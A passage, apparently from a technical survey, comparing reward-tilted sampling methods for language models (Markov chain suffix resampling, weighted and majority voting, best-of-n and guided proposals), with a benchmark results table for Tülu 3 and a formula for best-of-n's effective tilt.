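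This study also comes closest to testing how acceptance varies with the reward coefficient. As expected, fewer proposals were accepted as λ rose. But the proposals were new endings and the target lacked the base model, so the measured rates don't apply to whole-response proposals. The comparison with ordinary draws also favors the chain, because those draws were not weighted or selected, whereas SIR and the independence sampler would have used the same CometKiwi-XL scores to choose among them. The chain generates about half as many tokens as ordinary draws, but its proposals must be generated one after another. Translating 2,000 texts took about six hours with the chain and one hour with ordinary draws.

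Faria and Smith adjusted λ until the chain accepted about half of its proposals on 128 GSM8K training questions. This gave λ = 1 for a Llama model of 8 billion parameters with a reward model for mathematics, and λ = 2 for Tülu 3, an open model of the same size, with a general reward model. The procedure selects a target that the chain can sample, whether or not a user would want a stronger tilt. If the reward builds up evenly along a response and is roughly Gaussian, an acceptance rate of one half corresponds to λσ of about 1.5 for suffix resampling and 0.95 for whole responses.

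The answer here is chosen by majority vote over the chain's states, rather than taken from its last state. For open-ended tasks, it is the state whose wording overlaps most with the others. The scores below are percentages for Tülu 3 with 1,024 samples per question.

| Method | MATH500 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Redux | IFEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 31.6 | 74.3 | 45.3 | 57.1 | 59.3 | 53.5 |
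| Majority vote | 49.4 | 86.3 | 43.7 | 59.4 | 72.6 | 62.3 |
| Weighted vote | 53.0 | 85.2 | 46.1 | 62.2 | 49.5 | 59.2 |
| Suffix resampling | 58.0 | 87.8 | 51.5 | 62.5 | 75.4 | 67.1 |
| Majority vote, fine-tuned model | 55.8 | 87.9 | 45.4 | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.6 |

MATH500 contains harder mathematics. TruthfulQA and MMLU-Redux test knowledge, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions. The fine-tuned model in the last row was trained on the same preference data as the reward model. It scores slightly higher than suffix resampling on three of the five tests, but suffix resampling has the higher average because of its scores on MATH500 and TruthfulQA.

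The weighted vote is the most informative comparison. It draws whole responses independently and weights each by exp(λ r), so it is importance sampling for the same target. With the same λ and enough samples, both methods should agree. A plain independence chain that voted over its states would be a noisier version of this vote, and there is no reason to expect it to do better. The gains from suffix resampling in the table are therefore evidence, if anything, for regenerating endings, not for accepting and rejecting independent draws.

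Some of the gap, though, may come from something other than the proposals. With Gaussian rewards and λσ near 1.5, 1,024 independent draws give an effective sample size above 100, which should be plenty for a stable vote on GSM8K. Rewards may be more spread out on the other tests, since Faria and Smith tuned λ only on GSM8K. The weighted vote's score of 49.5 on IFEval is even odder, because it is below both the plain vote and best-of-n, the methods it reduces to as λ goes to zero and as λ grows.

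Best-of-n differs from the chain in its effective target as well as its sampler. Under strong assumptions, including Gaussian rewards, Faria and Smith show that its output resembles a tilted distribution with coefficient

λ*(n) = (1/σ) · { √(2 log n) − [log log n + log 4π] / [2 √(2 log n)] }

At n = 1,024 this gives λσ of about 3.1, twice the tilt strength implied by the chain's acceptance rate. The low scores for best-of-n therefore mainly show the effect of relying too heavily on an imperfect reward model. With the specialised mathematics reward model and up to 4,096 samples, best-of-n was ahead of suffix resampling for a while on GSM8K, but then its error rate began to rise while the chain's error rate kept falling. On GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers and wording of the same kind of question, the reward model was less reliable, and the chain needed a large budget to match the plain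 majority vote.

### Guided proposals

Another way to address low acceptance is to steer each candidate as the model writes it. Let V̂(s) be an estimate of V(s), the average weight of the responses the base model would produce from a partial text s, and set V̂ equal to exp(λ r) for complete responses. The guided proposal chooses the next token v in proportion to π₀(v | s) · V̂(s followed by v). If N(s) is the sum of these products over all tokens, the weight of a finished response is the product of N(s)/V̂(s) over its steps, up to a constant, and the chain uses this weight in place of exp(λ r). With a perfect estimate, every weight is the same and the chain accepts every candidate. Kurennoy and colleagues give the corresponding formula for mixtures of models and show that the comparison with SIR still holds if both methods use the guided proposals, although a poor estimate can leave guided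 proposals further from the target than unguided ones. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) also uses a Metropolis-Hastings correction to turn an easily sampled proposal into a chain with a reward-tilted target. Unlike the plain independence sampler, a guided sampler needs scores for unfinished responses, from a trained network or from trial continuations, and usually the model's next-token probabilities.
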